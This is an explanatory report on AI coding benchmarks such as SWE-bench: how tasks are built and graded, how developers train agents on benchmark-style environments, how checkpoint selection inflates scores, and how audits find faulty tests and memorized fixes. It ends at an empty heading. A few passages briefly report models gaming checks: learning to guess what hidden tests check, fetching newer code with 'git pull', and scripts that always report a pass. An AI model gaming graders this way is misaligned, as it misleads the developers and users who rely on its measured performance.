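# Training AI agents toward benchmarks, and how their scores compare with performance in real work

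## What agent benchmarks measure and how agents are trained

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a web browser. Companies advertise their agents with scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from solving 23.3% to 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely quoted programming test, in eight months. These scores don't measure how much more work programmers finish with the newer models, which could be far more or only slightly more.

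Most of the evidence on this question comes from software, where both scores and studies of real work are plentiful. Code suits benchmarks because a good benchmark task has to be hard to do and easy to check, and a computer can check code by running it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *SWE-bench*, which introduced the family of tests that includes SWE-bench Pro.

### One SWE-bench task, step by step

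SWE-bench draws its tasks from GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their files and the files' history in repositories. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept ("merge") or reject. Every SWE-bench task starts from an issue that a merged pull request has already resolved, so it has a human-written solution, which researchers call the gold patch.

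OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a benchmark task based on a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

1. The testers restore the repository to its state just before the fix, with the bug still in it.
2. The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue. It does not see the gold patch or the tests.
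3. The agent searches the files, looks for the cause and edits the code.
4. A program applies the edit and runs the tests that came with the original fix. In the SymPy case, a test checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the reported input. Such a test fails on the old code and must pass on the new code, so it carries the name "fail-to-pass".
5. The same program runs regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass. They show whether the edit has broken something else. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 of these per task.

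A program called the automated grader runs the tests and counts the task as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. Because nobody reads the code, a clumsy fix that passes counts as much as an elegant one, and a sound fix that the tests did not anticipate gets no credit.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the agent also needs a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. This is software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands, returns the results and records what has happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reported that OpenAI's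 model GPT-4o solved 23% of one set of tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch's own setup, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different one.

### How the builders chose the tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only the requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The best-performing model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

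Some of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had asked why a setting called `copy` had no effect. To pass the hidden test, the agent had to produce a warning message with the exact wording that the maintainers had worked out in a discussion it could not see. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. This rule, together with other flagged defects, eliminated 68.3% of the sample. From the rest, OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks released in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified,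 with no change to the model. Part of the rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

Verified became the standard benchmark in model announcements, but Brand and Denain found that it covers a narrow range of programming work. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and the rest tidy up existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and more than 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Those estimates may be optimistic. When engineers attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for the research organization METR, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But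 four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the typical fix in the "under 15 minutes" group changes only about five lines.

The selection procedure explains much of this profile. Merged pull requests that include tests tend to be small, self-contained repairs, and human reviewers then removed issues with unclear requests. Brand and Denain still regarded Verified as much more realistic than earlier programming puzzles. They read a very high score as strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle private code it has never seen, which is what most programmers work on.

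Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to repair two of these weaknesses: the small size of the fixes and the risk that models had already seen the answers. Working at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, they collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and divided them into three groups:

- 731 public tasks, from projects under "copyleft" licenses, whose terms Deng and colleagues expected to discourage companies from training on the code;
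- 858 tasks from other projects, which Scale AI keeps secret so that it can later check whether models do better on the public set alone;
- 276 tasks from private code that it bought from startups.

SWE-bench Pro excludes trivial edits and caps each project at 100 tasks. Its average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files in the original SWE-bench.

People also rewrote the task descriptions, adding lists of requirements and, where the tests depended on them, the names of the functions to be written. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attributed the drop to tests that reject reasonable solutions for differing from the expected one. The additions make the grading fairer, but they also give the agent a fuller specification than many programmers get. Some defects remained.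 OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Attempt, check, reward, update

Developers can also use the fail-to-pass test that grades a benchmark task to train a model. They first train a language model to predict text, and later improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward that depends on the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights accordingly. In the version that *Tulu 3* (2024) named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a simple program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero if it is wrong.

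For agents, one attempt can be a long series of commands and edits. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes how the reward then works. The model makes K separate attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward, r, with the average for the group:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two of the fixes pass the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the successful attempts an advantage of +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.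 Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. For *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company Prime Intellect had a smaller model try each mathematics and programming problem eight times, then used its success rate to filter out problems that were too easy.

The reward depends only on what the program checks, so writing readable code or making a good guess at what the user needed does not increase it unless the developer adds a check for that.

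A practice task of this kind comes with a workspace and an automatic check, and together the three make up a training environment. A SWE-bench task has the same parts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to train software agents, describes the benchmark as a "task context" plus a "gym environment" with the installed project, the test commands and the scoring scripts. In Prime Intellect's software environments, the agent receives a GitHub project and an issue, has up to 200 turns to fix it, and passes if the right tests change from failing to passing. A benchmark records the result, while a training run uses it to update the model. *INTELLECT-3* says that the same code can serve both purposes. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert sees the whole field moving in that direction.

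Developers can now largely automate the creation of training tasks in the benchmark's format. For GLM-5, the developers collected pairs of issues and pull requests, and used software to install each project, run its tests and sort them into fail-to-pass and regression tests. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Jimenez and colleagues had already released 19,000 training examples alongside the benchmark's test set in 2023, built from issues and pull requests in 37 projects outside the test set. Those examples did not need tests, because the model learned by imitating the human fixes. With either method, a model can practice the benchmark's format extensively without seeing any of its questions.

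### Field performance and time horizon

Field performance here means what an agent adds to real work. Researchers can measure it by the time people take, the output that colleagues or customers accept, or finished products. Each measure requires a comparison with what the same people would have done without the agent. A benchmark doesn't include that comparison. It also ends when the tests pass, though at work a colleague may still have to review the fix, ask for changes, merge it and release it.

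Another measure, the time horizon, looks closer to real work because it is measured in hours of human labor. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), arguing that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026).

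A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, which is usually much shorter. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of about that length, rather than being even on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were also new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish sooner. The time horizon therefore does not directly measure the hours an agent would save.

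### Where a gap can arise

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model performs in real work if the answers have leaked into its training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have been trained on both the issue and its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the gold patch (the reference fix) or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Such recall raises the score but doesn't help a model fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

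Faulty or narrow grading can make a benchmark score too low or too high. For example, a test may reject correct code because it doesn't use a particular function name, or pass incomplete work because the test covers only half of the request. Even tests that accurately check how code behaves leave out much of what a maintainer looks for before merging a change.

Benchmark tasks can also differ from real work. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, draws on that experience to reach a similar view in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It says models have trouble inferring what a user intends, respecting unwritten constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, and that most coding benchmarks miss these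 failings. Cognition was launching a rival benchmark, so it had a reason to find fault with the others, but METR's results are consistent with its view.

Finally, an organization may be unable to absorb what the agent produces. If a team's agents double the number of pull requests while the same three people review them, the extra changes may wait in a queue. The team would then release little more software than before, even if the agents' fixes were correct and their benchmark scores accurate. Improving the benchmark would not reveal this delay, because it begins after grading ends.

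## How a benchmark becomes a training target

A benchmark task has the same parts as a training environment, so a developer who wants a higher score can see what kind of practice would raise it. Turning the score into a target can make it a worse measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz argues that this happens with coding agents because high scores win customers, so companies tune their training to the tests that customers watch. He thinks models improve faster at "benchmark-shaped problems" than at other work as a result, but he gives no measurements. The effect depends heavily on how the benchmark gets into the training, which can range from copying the test questions to keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

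### Routes from test to training

The crudest method is to train on the test items, which teaches the model those answers and little else. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, calls this the "cardinal sin" of evaluation, and researchers agree that test items don't belong in training data. Developers can still include them by accident when they train on public text and code, so careful developers search for overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. The search covered similar meanings as well as identical passages, because a search for matching text would miss a paraphrased test item.

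A developer can train a model for a benchmark on new items that have the same format and come from the same kind of source. For SWE-bench, that means GitHub issues whose fixes came with tests, taken from projects outside the benchmark. The model practices finding and fixing bugs, but it also gets used to the conventions of the test, such as a single written issue and a hidden set of checks. Few developers call this cheating, and some benchmarks come with a set of practice items. Lambert describes the practice sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, as high-quality data, and considers it rational for a laboratory to train on them if it doesn't track its scores on those benchmarks. That leaves open what a laboratory should do when it advertises the scores.

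Developers can also build new environments modeled on the benchmark, for example by planting bugs in working code. This gives them as many practice tasks as they can afford, and they can aim the tasks at whatever the model gets wrong. Researchers openly publish these techniques as ordinary training methods. The benchmark may also set the standard for a good practice task. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes software that collects practice tasks in many programming languages and uses language models to discard the unsound ones. Its developers checked the models' judgments against human ratings of SWE-bench tasks.

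A benchmark can also become a training target when nothing in the training data resembles it. A developer trains several versions of a model, runs the benchmark on each and keeps the one that scores best. The versions may be checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, or models trained on different mixes of data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their pretraining data through extensive trials of this kind.

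Harness settings can raise a score without changing the model. Lambert reports that time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, by 6 to 15 points. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that an agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task and 70.8% with a procedure that drew on eight attempts. Most developers regard such tuning as ordinary engineering. It becomes misleading when a company compares its own tuned agent with a rival's untuned one, or when customers can't buy the settings behind the score.

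### Sutskever's explanation

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed that such choices help explain why models do better on tests than at work. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel had remarked that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever agreed, and gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first bug, and it can keep alternating between the two. He found it hard to see how a model that passed difficult evaluations could behave like this.

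One explanation Sutskever gave, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. He spent longer on how companies choose their training tasks. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, developers want all the data they can get, so they have little to choose. In reinforcement learning, they must choose from a huge range of possible environments. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams that keep producing new environments and adding them to the training mix. People on these teams want the model to do great on evaluations at release, so they ask which training would help with those tasks. He thought they draw inspiration from the tests "inadvertently".

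Such practice would do little harm if models generalized well, because a model that learned to pass programming tests would also learn to program with good judgment. Sutskever thinks models generalize far worse than people. He asked Patel to imagine one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them.

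Patel liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". Reward hacking usually means that a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. In Patel's version, the researchers do this by focusing too much on the evaluations. He thought developers could either widen the set of environments to include tasteful, well-judged programming as well as competitions, or look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others. Sutskever regards poor generalization as the more fundamental problem.

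He offered this as a possible explanation and hadn't tested any of it. Part of it was hearsay, and the diagnosis serves the interests of a company whose founder wants the field to return to research. But people who build or use training environments describe similar habits.

*How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, from Mechanize, a company that sells environments, explains that laboratories test their models far more often than the public sees. The public may see one new score a month, but Ege Erdil, the chief technology officer, says that each released model has hundreds of unreleased checkpoints behind it, and that researchers need scores for those too. Otherwise they could work on a new training method for weeks without noticing that it made the model worse. Neighboring checkpoints differ only slightly, so researchers often run the same task dozens of times to tell a real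 improvement from luck, whereas a training run usually uses each task only a couple of times. His colleague Max Niederman describes this as optimization on two levels, in which the training algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward and the researchers adjust the training to earn better evaluation scores.

Lambert says that laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and publish some of the results at the end. In a 2025 talk, published in his newsletter Interconnects as *Crafting a good (reasoning) model*, he described how many small decisions that looked right at the time can unintentionally produce a model that excels on benchmarks but disappoints its users. Each team improves the model's measured performance in its own area, leaders want to release the model quickly, and qualities that nobody can measure get lower priority.

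The developers of the leading models don't disclose their training mixes, so outsiders can't count how many environments imitate a given benchmark or check which benchmarks a laboratory held out for a final test. The accounts from Sutskever, Lambert and Mechanize are therefore informed testimony. Mechanize also has a commercial reason to say that other companies' environments are poor.

### How much the best of ten checkpoints inflates a score

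The effect of choosing among checkpoints is easier to pin down, because much of it is arithmetic. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 tasks and that a developer has ten equally good checkpoints. Each would solve 70% of an unlimited supply of such tasks. On any particular 500, chance will push the score a little above or below 70%. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points.

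If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will on average lie 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

expected inflation ≈ 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points.

The developer would report about 73% without cheating, even though every checkpoint has a true success rate of 70%. With 100 checkpoints, the multiplier rises to about 2.5 and the expected inflation to about 5 points.

Real checkpoints inflate the score less, because they all take the same test. If the 500 tasks happen to be a little easy, all ten scores rise together and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. Checkpoints from one training run also tend to solve the same tasks. Suppose that every checkpoint always solves 275 of the tasks, never solves 75 and solves each of the other 150 half the time. The average is still 70%, but only the 150 uncertain tasks can separate one checkpoint from another. The standard deviation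 of the scores falls to about 1.2 points, and the expected gain from picking the best falls to 1.9. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the checkpoints' scores and σ is the standard error, the expected inflation from ten checkpoints is

1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

It shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

Repeated runs reduce the inflation further. If the developer ran each task 25 times and averaged the results, the 1.2 points of random variation would shrink to about a quarter of a point, and the best of ten checkpoints would gain only 0.4 points from luck. But repetition can't remove the advantage of a checkpoint that happens to suit these tasks. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, so a checkpoint that is unusually good with Django will keep scoring highest however often the developer repeats the test, though it may be no better than the others at programming in general. Researchers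 call this adaptive overfitting. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) cites several studies that looked for it by giving existing systems newly written tests.

*Arctic-SWE* (October 2026) reports a training curve in which a small model stayed near 60% on Verified from update 200 to update 440, with a peak of 62.0% at update 340. Luck could produce a difference of about two points in the example, but the curve alone isn't enough to tell how much of this one was luck.

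Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* by splitting Verified. They chose each run's checkpoint by its score on 100 tasks and reported its score on 397 others. With only 100 tasks to choose by, they may not have picked the best checkpoint, but a lucky score on those tasks could not inflate the reported one.

### Practice tasks modeled on SWE-bench

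Published training recipes describe in detail what leading laboratories keep private. Many use SWE-bench Verified to measure their results, and not only for marketing. *SERA* (2026), a method for training coding agents cheaply, uses it for every evaluation, while acknowledging that more comprehensive benchmarks exist. SWE-bench allows comparison with more models and methods than those benchmarks do, and researchers understand its distortions better.

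In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early set of practice environments. They ran SWE-bench's extraction script on other Python projects and collected 64,689 issues with fixes. Making the old code run was the hard part, and took about 200 hours of manual work on 11 projects, none of which appears in SWE-bench. This left 2,438 tasks in which the human fix passed more tests than the original code. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts and trained an open model to imitate them.

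Among other things, the model learned to keep working. Before training, the largest version repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the Verified tasks. Training generally made such loops rarer, and the model finished fewer attempts without editing any code. These habits should be useful well beyond SWE-bench.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure to save labor, first getting a current version of each project running and then breaking it. A language model rewrote functions or undid old pull requests, while other software changed operators or deleted conditions. Yang and colleagues kept a change only if it made at least one passing test fail, and had a language model write an issue describing the bug. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for about $1,360 and 20 hours of human labor. The 128 projects exclude the 12 in SWE-bench.

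Smaller experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that the form of a practice task matters. Bugs made by undoing real pull requests gave the best results, which the researchers expected because these tasks are closest to SWE-bench. A model trained on them solved 9.2% of Verified, though two other kinds of bug did almost as well. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the written description in each practice issue with one of the hidden tests. The resulting model tried to write a script to reproduce the bug before fixing it in only 127 of 500 Verified tasks, compared with 379 for a model trained on written issues.

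They also trained a model specifically for SymPy, one of the projects in the benchmark. They planted bugs in a version from before 2022 and collected 700 successful fixes. On 22 later SymPy tasks from Verified, extra training on those fixes raised their best model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%, but it slightly lowered performance elsewhere. The gain is about two tasks, so its size is uncertain, but it suggests that training on a project's code can help even when the test tasks are new.

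By 2026, software could do most of the construction. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, present OpenSWE, one of the strongest fully open recipes of the year. Its 45,320 environments come from about 12,800 Python projects. The process had several steps:

1. Fu and colleagues collected about 572,000 pull requests and kept those that had a written issue and changed more than the tests.
2. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 read each project's setup instructions, installed it and wrote a script to test the fix. They could add tests of their own.
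3. A program checked that the script failed before the human fix and passed after it.
4. Another agent read the logs to catch false successes, such as a script that always reported a pass.
5. The model GLM-4.7 attempted each task four times. Fu and colleagues kept successful attempts only from tasks that it had solved once or twice, which removed the easiest and hardest ones.

They also discarded any attempt that used the command `git pull`, which can download newer code. About 13,000 successful attempts remained. The environments cost $891,000 to build, and the attempts and filtering cost another $576,000.

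The table compares these sets with the run in *Arctic-SWE*, which used tasks from R2E-Gym, a similar collection. All the models come from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and "32B" means 32 billion adjustable weights.

| Practice set | Tasks | Model | Training | Verified, before | Verified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Imitation of 491 attempts | 7.0% | 20.6% |
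| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Imitation of 5,016 attempts | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | Qwen2.5, 72B | Imitation of about 13,000 attempts | Not reported | 66.0% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,606 | Qwen3.5, 4B | Reinforcement learning | 47.4% | 62.0% |

Adding tasks from another collection raised the OpenSWE model's score to 68.0%. Fu and colleagues don't report its score before training, but they list a comparable recipe, Scale-SWE, that raised a Qwen3 model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. The rows of the table differ in both harness and model, so they can't be used to rank the practice sets, but they show that a model can gain tens of points from benchmark-style practice without seeing the benchmark's answers.

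Before the extra training, a 32B model from 2024 solved 7% of the tasks, while a 4B model from 2026 solved 47.4%. Newer models may be more capable, and their developers may also have already trained them on similar tasks. If so, their starting scores already reflect some training of this kind.

Fu and colleagues also compared the 72B model with the base model it was trained from on nine tests other than SWE-bench. The trained model scored 9 points higher on HumanEval, which tests the writing of short functions, and 12 points higher on MATH-500, but only 1 point higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU. These gains suggest that some of what the model learned from software tasks carried over to mathematics. But the base model had learned to predict text rather than to answer questions, so it may have done badly partly because the format was unfamiliar.

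Practice tasks that copy a benchmark's format can also copy its defects. In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited practice tasks in SWE-Gym, using two families of language models to check the tests and write alternative fixes. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one test that rejected a correct fix, often because the test required something the issue didn't mention. Flawed tasks that no attempt solves do little harm in reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from them. Those that the model sometimes solves do more harm, because training then favors fixes that happen to match the unstated requirement. Erdil describes the same problem at Mechanize, saying that models trained on broken tasks learn to guess what a hidden test will check, and that their written reasoning sometimes shows them doing it.

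Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained the same 9B model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the original tasks did. Dropping the tasks the model never solved brought no such gain. So part of what a model learns from flawed training tasks doesn't help it even on other benchmarks.

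### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, other than copying the test questions. Examples include adding practice questions in the evaluation's format and choosing training data based on evaluation scores. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading. One model may outscore another only because its developer prepared it better for that kind of test.

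To measure the effect, they compared 56 language models on MMLU, whose questions are multiple choice, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding such practice to pretraining. Newer models might score higher just because they used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

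A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random error. The fit estimates α, how fast accuracy grows with computing power; c, the point at which it starts to grow; and θ, the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same computing power. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

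To correct for differences in preparation, they trained all 56 models on the same task-specific data and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ fell to a small value that was not statistically significant. Most of the newer models' lead seems to have come from task-specific training that the older models had not received.

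Two further experiments support this reading. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained a lead similar to the one the newer models had shown. The lead disappeared when all the older models received the training. The researchers also rewrote two tests on which newer models had no apparent advantage, turning the questions into multiple choice in the style of MMLU. The newer models then scored higher than the older ones. Practice with multiple-choice questions, unlike memorized answers, would explain that change.

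The correction also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before the shared training, a model's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Afterward, the rankings agreed much better.

A weakness is that the result depends on which preparation the evaluator chooses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that different training sets moved one model's score on a mathematics test by more than 16 points. They proposed a method that needs only one solved example. The model then practices on the benchmark's questions without their answers and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Before this treatment, a group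 of models trained for mathematics outscored their common base model by 27 points on average. Afterward, the gap almost disappeared, although models trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

The original scores are still accurate. The newer models did answer more questions correctly as released, which is how most customers use them. But if giving the models the same small amount of training can remove a lead, the lead is weak evidence of a broader ability. Such a lead matters most to customers whose tasks resemble the test.

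This correction is harder to apply to coding agents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, like Wang and Heckel, used models whose weights they could change, which outsiders can't do with most leading commercial models. Suitable practice data may also be scarce or secret, and agent tasks cost far more to run than multiple-choice questions.

### The case for practicing the skill

Many developers would defend training toward benchmarks by arguing that a good benchmark describes something people want. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bugs to fix in software that people use. A model trained only to predict text is poor at this, and later training is meant to make it better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why training shouldn't draw on knowledge of the tasks ahead. A company that needs an agent to repair Python code has no reason to object that the agent practiced doing so.

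A high score from a model with no special preparation suggests that it can handle many kinds of programming, because it did well on a kind it hadn't practiced. The same score after heavy practice gives a buyer much weaker evidence of this. A developer could make up for much of this by disclosing which benchmarks guided the training and reporting results on others that played no part in it.

The defense also assumes that the benchmark rewards the skill it is meant to measure. A model that learns to reproduce a bug before fixing it can become more useful as well as score higher. But learning to guess the function name used in a hidden test improves only the score, because a programmer who wanted a particular name would specify it.

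## Checking a benchmark for leaked answers and faulty tests

Hidden function names and remembered fixes can distort a score, so researchers audit benchmarks to see how common they are. An audit often starts with the tasks that good models keep failing, because a test that rejects correct work makes its task look very hard. Several engineers review each task and classify its faults, and the auditors then prompt the models to check whether they have memorized the answers. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in this way in February 2026 and reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Pro five months later. After each audit, it withdrew its support for the benchmark.

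### Engineers review the tasks that models fail

The Verified audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these 138 because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit confirmed serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests rejected working fixes over details of how the code was written. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

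One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails with an import error.

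The other common fault is tests that check for changes the task description doesn't mention, as in one SymPy task. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent only the report about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

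The 59.4% figure covers only tasks OpenAI picked that a strong model had trouble with. Faulty tests are one cause of such trouble, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the share would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. It could well be higher, because the engineers didn't review the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and a test weak enough to pass unfinished work is hard to find among a model's failures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark that now labels it "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the error rate.

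### Questioning models about the answers

If these tasks are nearly impossible to solve fairly, a model that solves many of them may have learned about the solutions in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting, recalled that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django's release notes do list the setting under version 4.1, but a programmer working on the issue at the time could not have read them.

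OpenAI then searched for such memories systematically, using one model to question others:

1. GPT-5 received a task's identification number, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach according to the replies. It could also supply the opening words of a reply for the other model to continue.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out.
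4. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models that OpenAI tested produced details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2 was given part of one task's description and reproduced the fix, including the exact condition it added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix changed, and reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third task and its reference fix, including line numbers.

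These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers. We can't tell from them how much memory raised the models' scores, because a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may still solve the task without relying on it. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) gives rates from a similar test that people ran. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and checked its replies for details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The weaker signs included naming the right file or function, which a model might do from general knowledge of the project.

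### Separating memory from skill

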